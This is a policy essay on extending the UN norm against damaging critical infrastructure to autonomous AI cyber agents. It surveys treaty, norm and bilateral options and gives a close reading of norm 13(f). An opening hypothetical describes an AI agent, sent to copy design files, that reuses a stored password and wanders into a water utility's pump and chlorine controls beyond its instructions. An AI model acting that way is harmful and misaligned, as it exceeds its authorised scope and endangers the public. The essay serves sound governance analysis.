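# Red lines for autonomous AI cyber operations based on the UN norm protecting critical infrastructure

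## The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure

Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations recommended that states refrain from using such operations to damage critical infrastructure, meaning the services a society depends on, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems. AI systems can now carry out many steps of a cyber operation without a person directing each one. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want to build on the 2015 recommendation with a "red line" that would put certain targets off limits to any AI system acting on its own.

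Suppose an intelligence service sends an AI agent, a program in which an AI model issues commands and acts on the results, into an engineering company's network to copy its design files. The agent finds a stored password, tries it on every machine it can reach, and discovers that the password opens a maintenance connection to one of the company's customers, a municipal water utility. The connection leads to the computers that run the pumps and set the chlorine dose. The agent's instructions do not mention the utility. If it keeps trying commands to see what they do, it may cut off a town's water. What rule, if any, puts the utility off limits?

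The criminal law of the utility's country probably forbids the intrusion, but a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from that law. Norm 13(f), named after its paragraph in the experts' 2015 report, is the rule between states that comes closest to forbidding it. The norm covers water utilities, but it is voluntary and applies only to states, and its drafters had human operators in mind.

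### How the eleven norms came about

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small group of state-appointed specialists who study a problem for the UN General Assembly and report by consensus. Six such groups have worked on cyber security since 2004. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) dates the first real discussion of norms to the second group, which in 2010 noted only that states lacked a shared understanding of the subject. The third group concluded in 2013 that existing international law applies to states' use of computers, and it treated law and norms under one heading. The fourth group separated the two and wrote the list of norms that states still use.

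That group had experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United States, Israel and Pakistan. They met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus on the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). Paragraph 13 of the report contains eleven recommendations, (a) to (k). In *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary for the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Grigsby (2015) credited the norms on critical infrastructure to the United States, which had been promoting them. Grigsby expected each side to claim a win and Russia to present the list as a step towards new international law.

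A text agreed among 20 experts does not commit the other members of the UN. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, calling on all member states to be guided by the experts' report in their use of information and communications technology (ICT) (United Nations, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2015). The UN uses "ICT activity" to mean any action through that technology, including cyber operations.

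The norms are voluntary, and the resolution did not make them binding. The United Nations experts of 2015 offered them as recommendations for "voluntary, non-binding norms, rules or principles", and added that norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. A state that disregards norm 13(f) therefore incurs no legal liability for that alone. The experts hoped to give governments a shared standard for judging one another's activities and intentions. Binding law exists alongside the norms. Grigsby thought that the UN Charter's ban on the use of force already covered disruptive and destructive cyber operations, and therefore found it hard to see what the new norm clarified.

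### The text of norm 13(f) and its companions

Under norm 13(f), a state "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that breaches its obligations under international law and that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of such infrastructure to serve the public. Nearly every phrase limits the norm, and governments interpret some of them differently.

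Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm society. The UN keeps no master list of them, but its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) gives examples: health care, energy, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications, elections and the technical core of the internet. The report leaves each state to decide which of its own systems count, and warns that naming some sectors does not condone attacks on the others. It singles out infrastructure because damage to it can cascade across borders, the population bears the harm, and an attack can escalate into conflict.

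National lists of critical infrastructure differ widely. In 2015, Grigsby counted sixteen critical sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. The American list was broad enough to include film studios, so North Korea's attack on Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure under the US definition. The experts themselves name water supply as an example of critical infrastructure, so the water utility discussed here clearly qualifies.

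Four of the other ten norms bear on the same kind of attack:

- Norm 13(c): a state should not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means.
- Norm 13(g): a state should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure.
- Norm 13(h): a state should answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and requests to curb an attack that comes from its own territory.
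- Norm 13(k): a state should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who handle cyber incidents, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

These companion norms extend protection to cases that norm 13(f) misses. Norm 13(f) covers only operations that a state conducts or supports, so it would not apply if a criminal gang had sent the agent on its own. Norms 13(c) and 13(h) would still apply to the state hosting the gang's servers. Once that state learned of the attack, other governments could expect it to take reasonable steps to end it. The United Nations experts of 2021 did not, however, ask states to monitor all traffic on their territory or to guarantee that their help would work.

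This arrangement can be slow. Grigsby reported in 2015 that one national response team's request to another often went unanswered for days. An agent that issues commands seconds apart could finish its work long before a reply came, so a rule that keeps it away from the pumps is more valuable than a promise of help afterwards.

### From the 2015 report to the Global Mechanism

The fifth GGE ended in 2017 without a consensus report, but the groups that followed it reaffirmed the eleven norms. From 2019 to 2021, the sixth GGE, with experts from 25 states, worked in parallel with the first Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a negotiation open to all member states. The OEWG finished in March 2021 and recommended that states survey how they were carrying out the norms. The GGE finished in May and added an explanation of each norm. A second OEWG ran from 2021 to July 2025, when it adopted the United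 Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), in which states again reaffirmed all eleven norms and described them as voluntary. The General Assembly endorsed that report in resolution 80/16, along with the Global Mechanism, a permanent successor to the working groups. The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of its two thematic groups for 7–11 December 2026.

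One of those thematic groups will deal with how emerging cyber threats and new technology affect critical infrastructure, so AI is likely to come up. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that delegations at the July plenary described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for software flaws, speeds up operations and lets attackers with fewer resources take part. The summary also notes calls to avoid repeating discussions of AI governance under way elsewhere in the UN.

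A new UN norm on autonomous AI would be difficult to negotiate. In the records of the second OEWG, Kastelic found no state that explicitly opposed the existing norms, although Cuba and Iran questioned their legitimacy and Russia and Nicaragua were among those that doubted their effectiveness. States remained divided over whether to go beyond the eleven existing norms. Most of the states that spoke wanted to put those norms into practice, while a smaller number wanted new norms or a binding treaty. In 2024 the chair invited proposals for new norms and received some on AI, but none gained enough support to enter the final report.

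The same dispute has now moved to the new body, the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, a mid-2026 analysis from an EU-funded cyber diplomacy project, points out that the Mechanism works by consensus, which gives any state a veto in practice. Campaigners may also struggle to take part, since states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied for accreditation in the first round, and a single objection was enough to block an applicant, with no reasons required. In the near term, winning agreement on a twelfth norm looks harder than interpreting norm 13(f) to cover autonomous operations or writing a red line on the same subject elsewhere.

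### Autonomous operations and lines drawn by target

None of the eleven norms mentions AI. In their 2025 United Nations report, states observed that large language models had made malicious cyber activity easier, but for threats of every kind they recommended only further discussion. EU Cyber Direct argues that AI introduces forms of autonomy that strain norms written for conduct under human direction.

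An autonomous cyber operation is one in which an AI system chooses and carries out the steps, possibly including the targets, without a person approving each one. A person may still set the goal, start the agent and be able to stop it. An operator who asks a model to explain a flaw in a firewall, and then decides where to use the answer, is receiving AI assistance, not running an autonomous operation. The distinction depends on who decides the next step and has little to do with the model's skill. Even a mediocre agent is acting autonomously if it moves from machine to machine without waiting for a person to approve each command.

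Real operations will often fall between full human control and full autonomy. An operator might approve the initial break-in and leave the agent to navigate the network on its own, or might approve so many commands that nobody reads them. Drafters have to decide whether such approval counts. In the water example, the step that matters is crossing the maintenance connection. If an officer saw that the next machine belonged to a water utility and told the agent to proceed, this was a state operation with an advanced tool, and norm 13(f) can apply much as it would to any other. If the agent crossed by itself, no human chose the utility as a target, and it is much less clear what the state "intentionally" did.

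A target-based red line is meant for the second situation. It prohibits an AI system from attacking specified targets on its own, such as hospitals, power grids or water utilities. A capability-based line would restrict a model once it could do certain things, such as break into a well-defended network unaided, whatever its users intended. A harm-based line would prohibit operations whose consequences passed some threshold of deaths or financial loss, whatever the target.

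Naming targets is appealing partly because governments have already accepted that they should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, a commitment they repeated in 2021 and 2025. A drafter can present a rule against AI agents attacking water utilities on their own as an extension of that commitment. Negotiators would have to start from scratch on a threshold for model capability, because none of the eleven norms refers to how powerful a tool is.

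There is also a practical reason to define the red line by target. To apply a line based on capability, somebody has to test the model, persuade others to accept the test, and repeat the process as models improve. To apply a line based on harm, somebody has to forecast the damage before the operation or measure it afterwards, when it is too late to prevent. A rule that names water utilities requires no measurement of the model and will not need revising when a stronger one appears. Getting an agent to recognize that it has reached a water utility is a separate and hard problem.

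The existing agreement, however, is only a voluntary norm about governments' own conduct. It covers only acts that already breach international law, and each state defines for itself which infrastructure is protected. A red line for autonomous AI would also have to cover the companies that build and run the agents, and apply even when no official intended any damage. Grigsby's early objection also becomes more serious. If definitions of critical infrastructure are so broad that almost any disruptive incident affects some part of it, a recommendation can still work because states will interpret it flexibly. A flat prohibition allows much less flexibility, so its drafters would need a shorter and more exact list of targets than the norm has ever had.

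Governments could still begin without a new agreement. The United Nations experts of 2021 encouraged states to adopt policies and laws that keep their own cyber activities consistent with norm 13(f), and to put those activities under "comprehensive review and oversight". A government could follow this advice by ordering its intelligence service not to let an AI agent enter a foreign water system without human approval. In the example, such an order would have given the service a reason to program the agent to stop at the maintenance connection and ask for approval.

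## Proposals to put critical infrastructure off limits to autonomous AI

A government can order its own intelligence service to keep AI agents out of foreign water systems, but that order doesn't restrain other states. To get similar restraint from them, the government has to ask for a commitment and choose its form. The forms differ in who has to agree and whether the commitment is binding.

| Form | What states would do | Who has to agree | Legal force |
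|---|---|---|---|
| Reaffirmation | Declare that norm 13(f) covers operations by AI agents | Any state or group of states that wishes to | None |
| Guidance | Explain in a UN document what the norm asks of a state that uses AI agents | All members of the Global Mechanism | None |
| New norm | Add a twelfth norm on autonomous operations | All members of the Global Mechanism | None |
| Treaty | Accept a prohibition and pass laws to enforce it | The states that join | Binding on those states |
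| Pact between two powers | Promise each other to keep AI agents away from certain targets | Two governments | Binding or political, as they choose |

### Reaffirming that the norm covers AI agents

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee, Rosen and colleagues), published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studies AI systems that could run a complex cyber campaign alone for weeks or months, at the level of a top criminal group or a state-backed team. It makes a detailed case for states to affirm that the norms against attacking critical infrastructure, civilian targets and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) apply to such agents. NC3 is the set of systems a state uses to warn of nuclear attack and control its nuclear weapons.

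Proponents of these limits do not ask for a general ban on autonomous cyber agents, because they expect one to fail. States have debated lethal autonomous weapons at the UN for years without banning them. Governments will also want cyber agents for purposes they consider legitimate, such as long-running espionage and campaigns against illicit weapons programmes. Putting only certain targets off limits partly addresses this problem, since states could still use their agents elsewhere. But telecommunications networks are both critical infrastructure and a rich source of intelligence, so spy agencies will want to know whether the limit forbids listening in on a telephone company or only disrupting it.

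Kraprayoon and colleagues word their recommendation in more than one way, so a drafter has to choose. In their summary, they recommend that states affirm that existing norms against *attacking* infrastructure apply to autonomous agents. In their chapter on global governance, they recommend that states commit, at a minimum, not to *deploy* autonomous agents against infrastructure and civilian targets. An intelligence service that sends an agent to copy a telephone company's call records has arguably deployed it against the company without attacking anything. The affirmation would also be subject to every qualification in norm 13(f), including the condition that the act already breaches international law. The commitment not to deploy lacks that condition, so it is much stronger, but states would be much harder to persuade to accept it.

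If states affirmed the norm only for agents as skilled as a top hacking group, their statement would not cover the agent in the water utility example, which needed only a reused password. It would also require capability testing, which a red line based on targets is supposed to make unnecessary. The term "autonomous agents" avoids both problems. The UN experts of 2021 did not include NC3 among their examples of critical infrastructure, so a state that put it off limits would be making a new promise, whatever verb the text used.

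States already use reaffirmation to specify what the norm covers. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Vanuatu invited other states during the debate on norms on 21 July 2026 to affirm that the norms on critical infrastructure protect systems for disaster preparedness and response. This did not require reopening the 2015 text. A group of governments could similarly affirm that the norm covers operations by AI agents, without waiting for the rest, and a state that refused to join would face some pressure to explain why it thought the norm applied only to human operators.

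Such a statement would still leave open who is responsible when an agent picks its own target. Kraprayoon and colleagues want states to discuss this gap, because damage that no operator could have foreseen may fall outside a state's existing legal duties. They raise the option of strict liability, which would need a binding agreement and would make a state liable for damage to critical infrastructure after it lost control of its agent, even if no one had been careless.

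### Adding guidance to the norm

Guidance would add to the GGE's general explanations of 2021 by explaining how norm 13(f) applies to states that use AI agents, without changing the eleven norms. The second OEWG began but did not finish drafting a voluntary checklist of practical actions for implementing each norm. In the July debate at the United Nations, the EU and South Korea described the checklist as a living document that the Global Mechanism should develop. Israel also saw some use in it, but only after states had carefully revisited it and redrafted it where necessary.

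An entry on AI agents could draw on the domestic controls that Kraprayoon and colleagues propose for governments. They suggest that a president or minister approve high-risk offensive operations based on a documented risk assessment, and that legislative committees oversee the programme. If an agent is meant to destroy physical equipment, a person would monitor it at all times and be able to override it. To adapt these controls to norm 13(f), an entry might ask each state to make its agents stop and get an official's approval before sending any command to equipment that runs another country's water, power or hospital services. Engineers can implement that requirement, whereas a bare statement that the norm applies to AI doesn't specify anything for them to build.

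Under a rule requiring human approval, an official may still approve an attack on a water utility. The rule guarantees that a person decides, but it relies on norm 13(f) to discourage that person from approving the attack. This may be enough for a red line on *autonomous* attacks, but a drafter who wants to rule out every attack on the utility also needs a prohibition.

Guidance also depends on what states are willing to report. The Netherlands hoped that the checklist would become the basis for voluntary self-reporting, and several delegations described their own progress to the United Nations in July. Canada cited a new law on the cyber security of finance, telecommunications and energy companies, South Africa cited its Critical Infrastructure Protection Act of 2019, and Albania cited its rules on certification and incident response. These measures all protect the state's own systems, and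 none of the three delegations described a limit on what its own services may do to anyone else's, which is what states would be asked to report under an entry on AI agents.

The Global Mechanism's thematic group on emerging threats is the natural place to draft the entry. UNIDIR names Australia and Egypt as the group's co-facilitators. It says Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other group, which covers the capacities states need to protect infrastructure and carry out the norms. To prepare for the December meetings, the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, wrote to states about topics at the end of August and sent out guiding questions in mid-November.

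Most delegations that suggested topics had asked for more familiar ones than AI agents. South Africa and Malawi wanted the group on emerging threats to discuss norms 13(f), (g) and (h). On the plenary's opening day, South Korea and Germany proposed discussing critical infrastructure protection and ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Switzerland asked to discuss the danger that malicious use of AI by states and criminals poses to infrastructure, and suggested that UNIDIR could write scenarios for the groups to work through. A scenario in which an AI agent entered a water utility's systems without anyone ordering it to would make the groups address autonomy directly.

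According to the United Nations transcript of 20 July, China objected to letting the chair choose topics based on which seemed to have more support, saying this turned consensus into a kind of vote. New Zealand stressed that the groups' meetings are informal and valued them for that reason. But the groups' recommendations have no standing until a plenary adopts them, and the next plenary is in 2027. Guidance on AI agents could therefore arrive a year or more after a joint statement by willing governments, though it would have the advantage that every state had accepted it.

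### Writing a twelfth norm

A new norm could explicitly cover an AI agent that no one directed at its target. South Africa's proposal for a norm on AI-powered operations was among those that failed in the second OEWG. In July 2026, the country took a more gradual approach, telling the United Nations plenary that implementing the existing norms would reveal gaps in them.

Much of that debate was over the old question of whether to carry out the existing norms or add to them. China asked for new norms on several subjects, including the protection of critical infrastructure and the effect of AI on cyber security. It wanted safeguards around frontier AI models, the most advanced systems. It also proposed that states should not use cyber means to damage one another's energy, transport, water, finance and public services, or to steal or damage key data in those systems. As China presented it, this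 proposal goes further than norm 13(f) by naming sectors and covering theft, and it omits that norm's condition about international law. But China listed AI and infrastructure as separate subjects, and a target-based red line for autonomous AI would have to combine them.

Pakistan came closer to proposing such a line when, in the preceding discussion of threats, it called for clear international commitments that critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, remain strictly off limits in peace and in war. It mentioned AI in the same statement but did not limit the commitments to AI. Iran wanted the chair to compile every proposed norm into a single draft for states to negotiate alongside the checklist.

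On the other side, the Pacific Islands Forum, whose members include Australia and New Zealand, wanted the eleven existing norms fully implemented first. Tonga, which spoke for the Forum, added on its own behalf that drafting new language takes time away from helping states act on the language they have. Kiribati said it has no experts to spare for an open-ended negotiation and is still working out which of its own systems are critical. Israel saw no use in new norms while some states flout the existing ones. South Korea and Switzerland also wanted implementation first.

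These objections are about priorities and resources, and hardly any of them is an argument that a norm on AI agents would be wrong. Several states did not rule out new norms. Thailand was willing to discuss additional norms in response to emerging threats, provided they did not demand more than poorer states could deliver. Kiribati suggested considering what else was needed at the review conference at the end of the Mechanism's five-year cycle. Five years is a long time given how fast AI is changing, but the Mechanism decides by consensus, so a sponsor has to win over the states that want to wait as well as those that are opposed.

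Brazil argued that the norms have remained relevant through a decade of rapid innovation because their drafters focused on actions rather than specific technologies. It did not oppose new norms if states negotiated them by consensus in the Global Mechanism, but its observation supports the view that norms should stay technology-neutral. Norm 13(f) is about damage to infrastructure, whatever tool causes it. Proposing a separate norm on AI might encourage a government to argue that 13(f) never applied to AI agents, and if negotiations failed, that argument would be stronger than it was before the proposal.

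The weakness of strict neutrality is that autonomy can remove the person whose intention norm 13(f) refers to, and restating the norm does not solve this problem. A drafter can respect both concerns by describing the conduct without mentioning AI. For example, a norm might say that a state should not launch an operation that selects its own targets unless it has taken effective steps to keep that operation out of critical infrastructure. This would cover an AI agent, a self-copying worm, and later technologies that select their own targets. It would also apply when nobody intended the damage, because the fault would lie in launching the operation without those steps.

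States could also pursue such limits in the UN's separate discussions on military uses of AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study, examines what those discussions could learn from the experience with cyber norms, including on accountability and confidence-building. Using that forum would bring in officials who already deal with autonomy in weapons. But it could leave out intelligence agencies, which conduct many cyber operations and may not regard them as military, and it would disappoint states such as Brazil that want new cyber norms to come from the Global Mechanism.

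### Making the line binding

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the campaign with the most prominent supporters, urges governments to reach a binding international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have backed it, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

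The organisers endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples. The one on cyber operations would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The prohibition depends on what the agent can do and whether someone has released it without control. A company that published such an agent would cross the line before any attack took place. An intelligence service that sent a closely controlled agent into a foreign power grid might not cross it. The organisers' elaboration does include fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure. It also includes, whatever the target, mass phishing by novices and the discovery of software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

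In 2024, participants at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed in a statement that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because this red line is based on harm rather than on the target, it might not cover an agent that cut off a small town's water for an hour, though it would clearly cover one that emptied a bank. It would also cover a ruinous attack on a company that appears on no list of critical infrastructure, which a red line based on targets would permit.

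The main advantage of a treaty over a norm is that it can reach private companies. International law places few direct duties on private developers, as Kraprayoon and colleagues note, but a treaty can oblige each member state to regulate the companies in its territory. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* envisage national regulators that license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations, with an independent international body to check compliance. A company that sold an agent with no safeguard against entering a hospital network could then face a penalty even if no state had used the agent. Under the voluntary forms, such a penalty would exist only if governments passed the laws on their own initiative.

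The campaign is a long way from such a text. For the end of 2026, it suggests either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that opens them. The organisers report that six workshops took place in five countries within six months of the launch. One was the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, where 76 experts from 16 countries met in London. Offensive cyber capability was among six areas of risk that came up at every workshop, but experts who share a concern about cyberattacks can still disagree over whether to define the red line by target, capability or harm.

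Demands within the UN for binding rules on cyber security predate the concern about AI agents and come from a different group. In 2023, Russia and several partners circulated a concept for a UN convention covering all of international information security. In the July 2026 UN debate, Cuba called voluntary norms an intermediate step and asked for a broad legally binding instrument with permanent monitoring. Israel thought it premature to negotiate one without wide agreement on key concepts. Ukraine answered the claim that states would take binding rules more seriously by pointing out that the UN Charter is binding and has not stopped Russia from violating it. That example is hard to dismiss, but it shows only that binding law can fail, and many states do obey treaties that they would have ignored as recommendations. A campaign for an AI treaty would face the same dispute, and some governments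 would judge it by who else supported it.

Sponsors of a red line can avoid a veto by negotiating outside the UN's consensus bodies. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which a coalition of middle powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. Their absence from a treaty on cyber agents would matter more, because they are home to the leading AI developers and have the military and intelligence services most likely to use the agents. A coalition treaty could still control what companies sell and host in member countries. It would do little to protect a water utility from attack by a non-member, and criminals would ignore it. Dubber and Lazar, who argued in 2025 that military AI cyber agents threaten critical infrastructure worldwide, therefore proposed combining political measures with defensive AI and analogue backups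 that keep services running when computers fail.

Kraprayoon and colleagues consider a formal treaty premature or infeasible for now and prefer smaller steps, such as transparency measures, incident notification and shared verification standards. Starting with these steps seems better for a red line based on protected targets. A treaty would have to define those targets precisely enough for a court or regulator to apply the definition, and governments have not yet tried to write one that precise, even in a voluntary text.

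### A pact between two powers

The same researchers suggest that direct talks between states, beginning with the United States and China, may achieve more than UN forums. Two of them, Rosen and Kraprayoon, made their case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs* summarises their argument that autonomous cyber agents are a new category of threat that existing legal and policy frameworks were not designed for. They want governments to establish new international norms before the opportunity passes, which goes further than affirming that the existing norms apply.

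A pact between the United States and China would avoid the consensus rule and involve the two countries whose companies build most of the strongest AI models. There is a modest precedent. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* note that in 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be an obvious first target to put off limits, since each side has an overwhelming interest in preventing the other from mistaking a stray agent for the start of an attack.

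The 2024 understanding, however, required little of either government because it concerned how each side runs its own arsenal. A promise to keep agents out of the other side's NC3 would mean giving up a source of intelligence and trusting that the other government had done the same. An agent could also break the promise by accident, because military communications often run over networks that serve other users.

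Third countries would gain least from a pact between the United States and China. Vanuatu and Tonga would have no part in the talks, and a pact that protected only American and Chinese systems might make other countries' systems relatively more attractive targets. The negotiators could avoid this without giving up much by promising to keep their AI agents away from hospitals and water systems in any country. Other governments could then endorse the same wording, and a text that both powers supported would have a far better chance of acceptance in the Global Mechanism than one first proposed there.

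Two governments could also agree on a duty to warn each other, which is easier to arrange than an agreement among all UN members. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose that states negotiate shared protocols, before a crisis, for reporting agents that behave in unexpected ways. If an agent strayed into a water utility, a prompt call from the state that sent it could let the operators cut the connection before the pumps stopped. But by calling, the state would also be admitting to espionage. Unless the pact protected the caller from retaliation, its intelligence service might well stay silent and hope the intrusion went unnoticed.

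## What the norm forbids, phrase by phrase, and how states read it

Whatever form a red line takes, its drafters will probably borrow from the wording that states accepted in 2015. Norm 13(f) is a single sentence of 38 words, and a government could use several of its phrases to argue that its AI agent did nothing wrong. A text that only extends the norm to AI agents would keep those loopholes.

### "Should not"

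The words "should not" make the norm a recommendation, and governments disagree about how much weight it carries. Commenting on a draft report of the first OEWG, the United Kingdom wrote that General Assembly resolutions are "politically binding". On that view, a government that ignores the norm breaks a political commitment but not a law. The United States, also commenting on the draft, stressed that the norms are voluntary and wanted to delete a reference to "upgrading" them, in case it meant turning them into law. According to Kastelic, Russia has complained that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most developed cyber capabilities. China told the second OEWG that it wants to turn the political commitments into a binding instrument (*Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation*, 2025).

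The phrase does not say when the norm applies, but the United States reads it as limited to peacetime. NATO CCDCOE's *Voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible state behavior*, a page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reproduces a 2016 American statement that such norms apply during peacetime. An earlier American version was less clear. After Secretary of State John Kerry presented the principle in a speech in Seoul in May 2015, Lin (2015) noted in *Secretary of State John Kerry on "An Open and Secure Internet"* that the principle itself contained no exception for war, and wondered whether Kerry had just narrowed the US military's options.

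An intelligence officer can treat "should not" as a strong presumption and ask a superior for an exception. An engineer building an agent needs something more definite, such as a block on certain commands or a rule that the agent must stop and ask. The norm doesn't specify which, so each government has to decide. Pawlak (2026) argues similarly in *A UN Effect?* that the effect of all eleven norms depends mostly on what governments do to carry them out.

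### "Conduct or knowingly support"

A state conducts an operation when its own military or intelligence service carries it out. That remains true when the service uses an AI agent, much as it would with a virus. Support is harder to define. It presumably includes paying a hacking group, giving it tools or lending it servers, but only if the state does so knowingly.

The 2021 UN experts' report does not explain "knowingly" in norm 13(f). It does explain the word in norm 13(c), on the use of a state's territory, under which a state is expected to act once it is aware of a wrongful act or another party notifies it in good faith. If the same reading applies to 13(f), a government that supplies an agent to a contractor, learns that the agent is disrupting a hospital, and keeps paying for it is knowingly supporting the disruption. The government could claim ignorance for the period before it learned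 of the disruption.

It is also unclear what the state has to know. Suppose a government gives a friendly group an agent for spying, and the group uses it to shut down a power station. The government knew it was supporting a cyber operation but did not know the operation would do damage. On a narrow reading, the government has not violated the norm. China's language on territory is broader in some respects. According to the extracts in NATO CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, no state should knowingly allow its territory, or facilities and data under its government's control, to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. That wording does not require the activity to be unlawful, but it still applies only when the state knowingly allows it.

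AI agents make it easier for officials to avoid knowing what an operation is doing. An agent may log that it has reached a water utility hours before any official reads the entry, if one ever does. If only a person's knowledge counts, a service can protect itself by not reading the logs. A drafter could prevent this by treating a state as knowing anything in its agent's log that a reasonably attentive operator would have read.

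The phrase does not make a government responsible for every misuse of a general-purpose model it helped fund, because a funder seldom knows about a particular attack in advance.

### "Contrary to its obligations under international law"

The phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law" narrows the norm more than any other. As written, the norm covers an operation only if it both breaches the state's legal obligations and damages or impairs critical infrastructure, so a lawful operation that blacks out a city falls outside it. The word "its" narrows the norm further. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so the same operation could breach one state's obligations but not another's.

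The American proposal had no such condition. Just Security's *"International Cyber Stability" and the UN Group of Governmental Experts* quotes the version that a State Department official gave the US Senate in May 2015. That version is otherwise almost identical to the final text, but it covered intentional damage to critical infrastructure whether or not the damage was lawful. The condition appeared in the experts' report two months later. It protects, among other things, a state's freedom to act in self-defence, a right that the United States has asked to have included in UN texts whenever they mention the ban on force.

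Deleting the phrase about international law would not by itself restore the broader version. In March 2021 the first OEWG repeated the 2015 UN experts' statement that norms do not prohibit anything the law otherwise allows, and the UN experts repeated it two months later. That statement applies to all eleven norms, so a state could rely on it even if 13(f) did not mention law.

#### Is the norm circular?

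*Cyber Norm Development and the Protection of Critical Infrastructure*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), questioned what the norm adds to existing law just after the experts agreed on it. A state that damages another's infrastructure, it argued, already violates the principle of non-intervention and, if the damage is bad enough, the ban on the use of force. If the norm merely applies those rules to computers, it should be as binding as they are. If states need it because those rules have failed online, it is hard to see why a voluntary norm would succeed where two of the most fundamental rules of international law did not. The commentary added that norms usually develop from voluntary guidelines into binding rules, and this one seemed to go the other way.

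The qualifier strengthened the objection that the norm adds nothing to existing law. A critic of the American draft had to show that all intentional damage to infrastructure was already unlawful, but the final text explicitly covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law.

Defenders of the norm can answer that law and expectation serve different purposes. Many acts breach international law, and by singling out this one, states signal that they regard it as especially serious. A government accused of it then has to deny or justify the act, which is some evidence that a norm exists. A chapter in NATO CCDCOE's *International Cyber Norms* (2016) proposes a general test along these lines, in which states tacitly acknowledge a norm, even one they break, when they feel they must explain or deny breaking it.

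Another answer is that a norm naming critical infrastructure lets governments object to an attack without first proving that it was a use of force. Marina Kaljurand, Estonia's expert in the group that wrote the norm, argued in the same book that the most harmful cyberattacks may be those that hit critical infrastructure but fall below the threshold for force.

This second answer only partly succeeds. The norm does extend below the threshold of force, but the qualifier still requires a breach of some legal rule. Where no rule clearly applies, citing the norm adds nothing to an accuser's case. ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), an appeal by a Geneva foundation, argues that political restraint matters so much because the law is uncertain. It therefore calls on governments to confirm publicly that they will respect the norm "prohibiting cyber operations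 directed at critical infrastructure", which leaves out the qualifier. A government that confirmed the 2015 text word for word would be promising considerably less, and its promise would be subject to the legal uncertainty that the appeal was meant to avoid.

The objection is right about what the norm strictly prohibits, but the norm is still useful as a reason to condemn an attack that everyone agrees is unlawful. The problem for an autonomous agent is that whether an attack is unlawful may be in dispute.

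#### Which law do states have in mind?

The second OEWG's records show that governments disagreed about the law the qualifier refers to. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, list Australia, the Netherlands, Japan, Israel and the EU among those that thought existing law was sufficient and wanted to work out how it applies. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan wanted new binding rules to fill gaps. Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two approaches. The table sets out the positions of six states, drawn from that study, Kastelic's, and the states' own statements.

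| State | Status of the norms | International law | Bearing on norm 13(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, for peacetime | Too early to say that the law needs changing; self-defence must be acknowledged | Wanted to expand the 2021 guidance |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, but UN resolutions bind politically | Wanted the law of armed conflict discussed; opposes a sovereignty rule against certain cyber intrusions | Wanted existing norms carried out |
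| Australia | Sufficient if states carry them out | Existing law is sufficient, including the law of armed conflict | Wanted to expand the 2021 guidance |
| Netherlands | Wanted existing norms carried out with attention to human rights | Existing law is sufficient | Stressed effects across borders and the technical core of the internet |
| China | Wants them turned into binding commitments | The UN Charter applies; cautious about the law of armed conflict | Would add the theft of important data |
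| Russia | Doubts that voluntary norms work | Wants a new convention; cautious about the law of armed conflict | Prefers binding rules |

China is cautious about the law of armed conflict because it worries that discussing how to fight in cyberspace makes fighting there seem legitimate. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complains near the start of *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021) that some states treat cyberspace as a new battlefield. Kaljurand argued the opposite, that acknowledging legal limits deters attacks.

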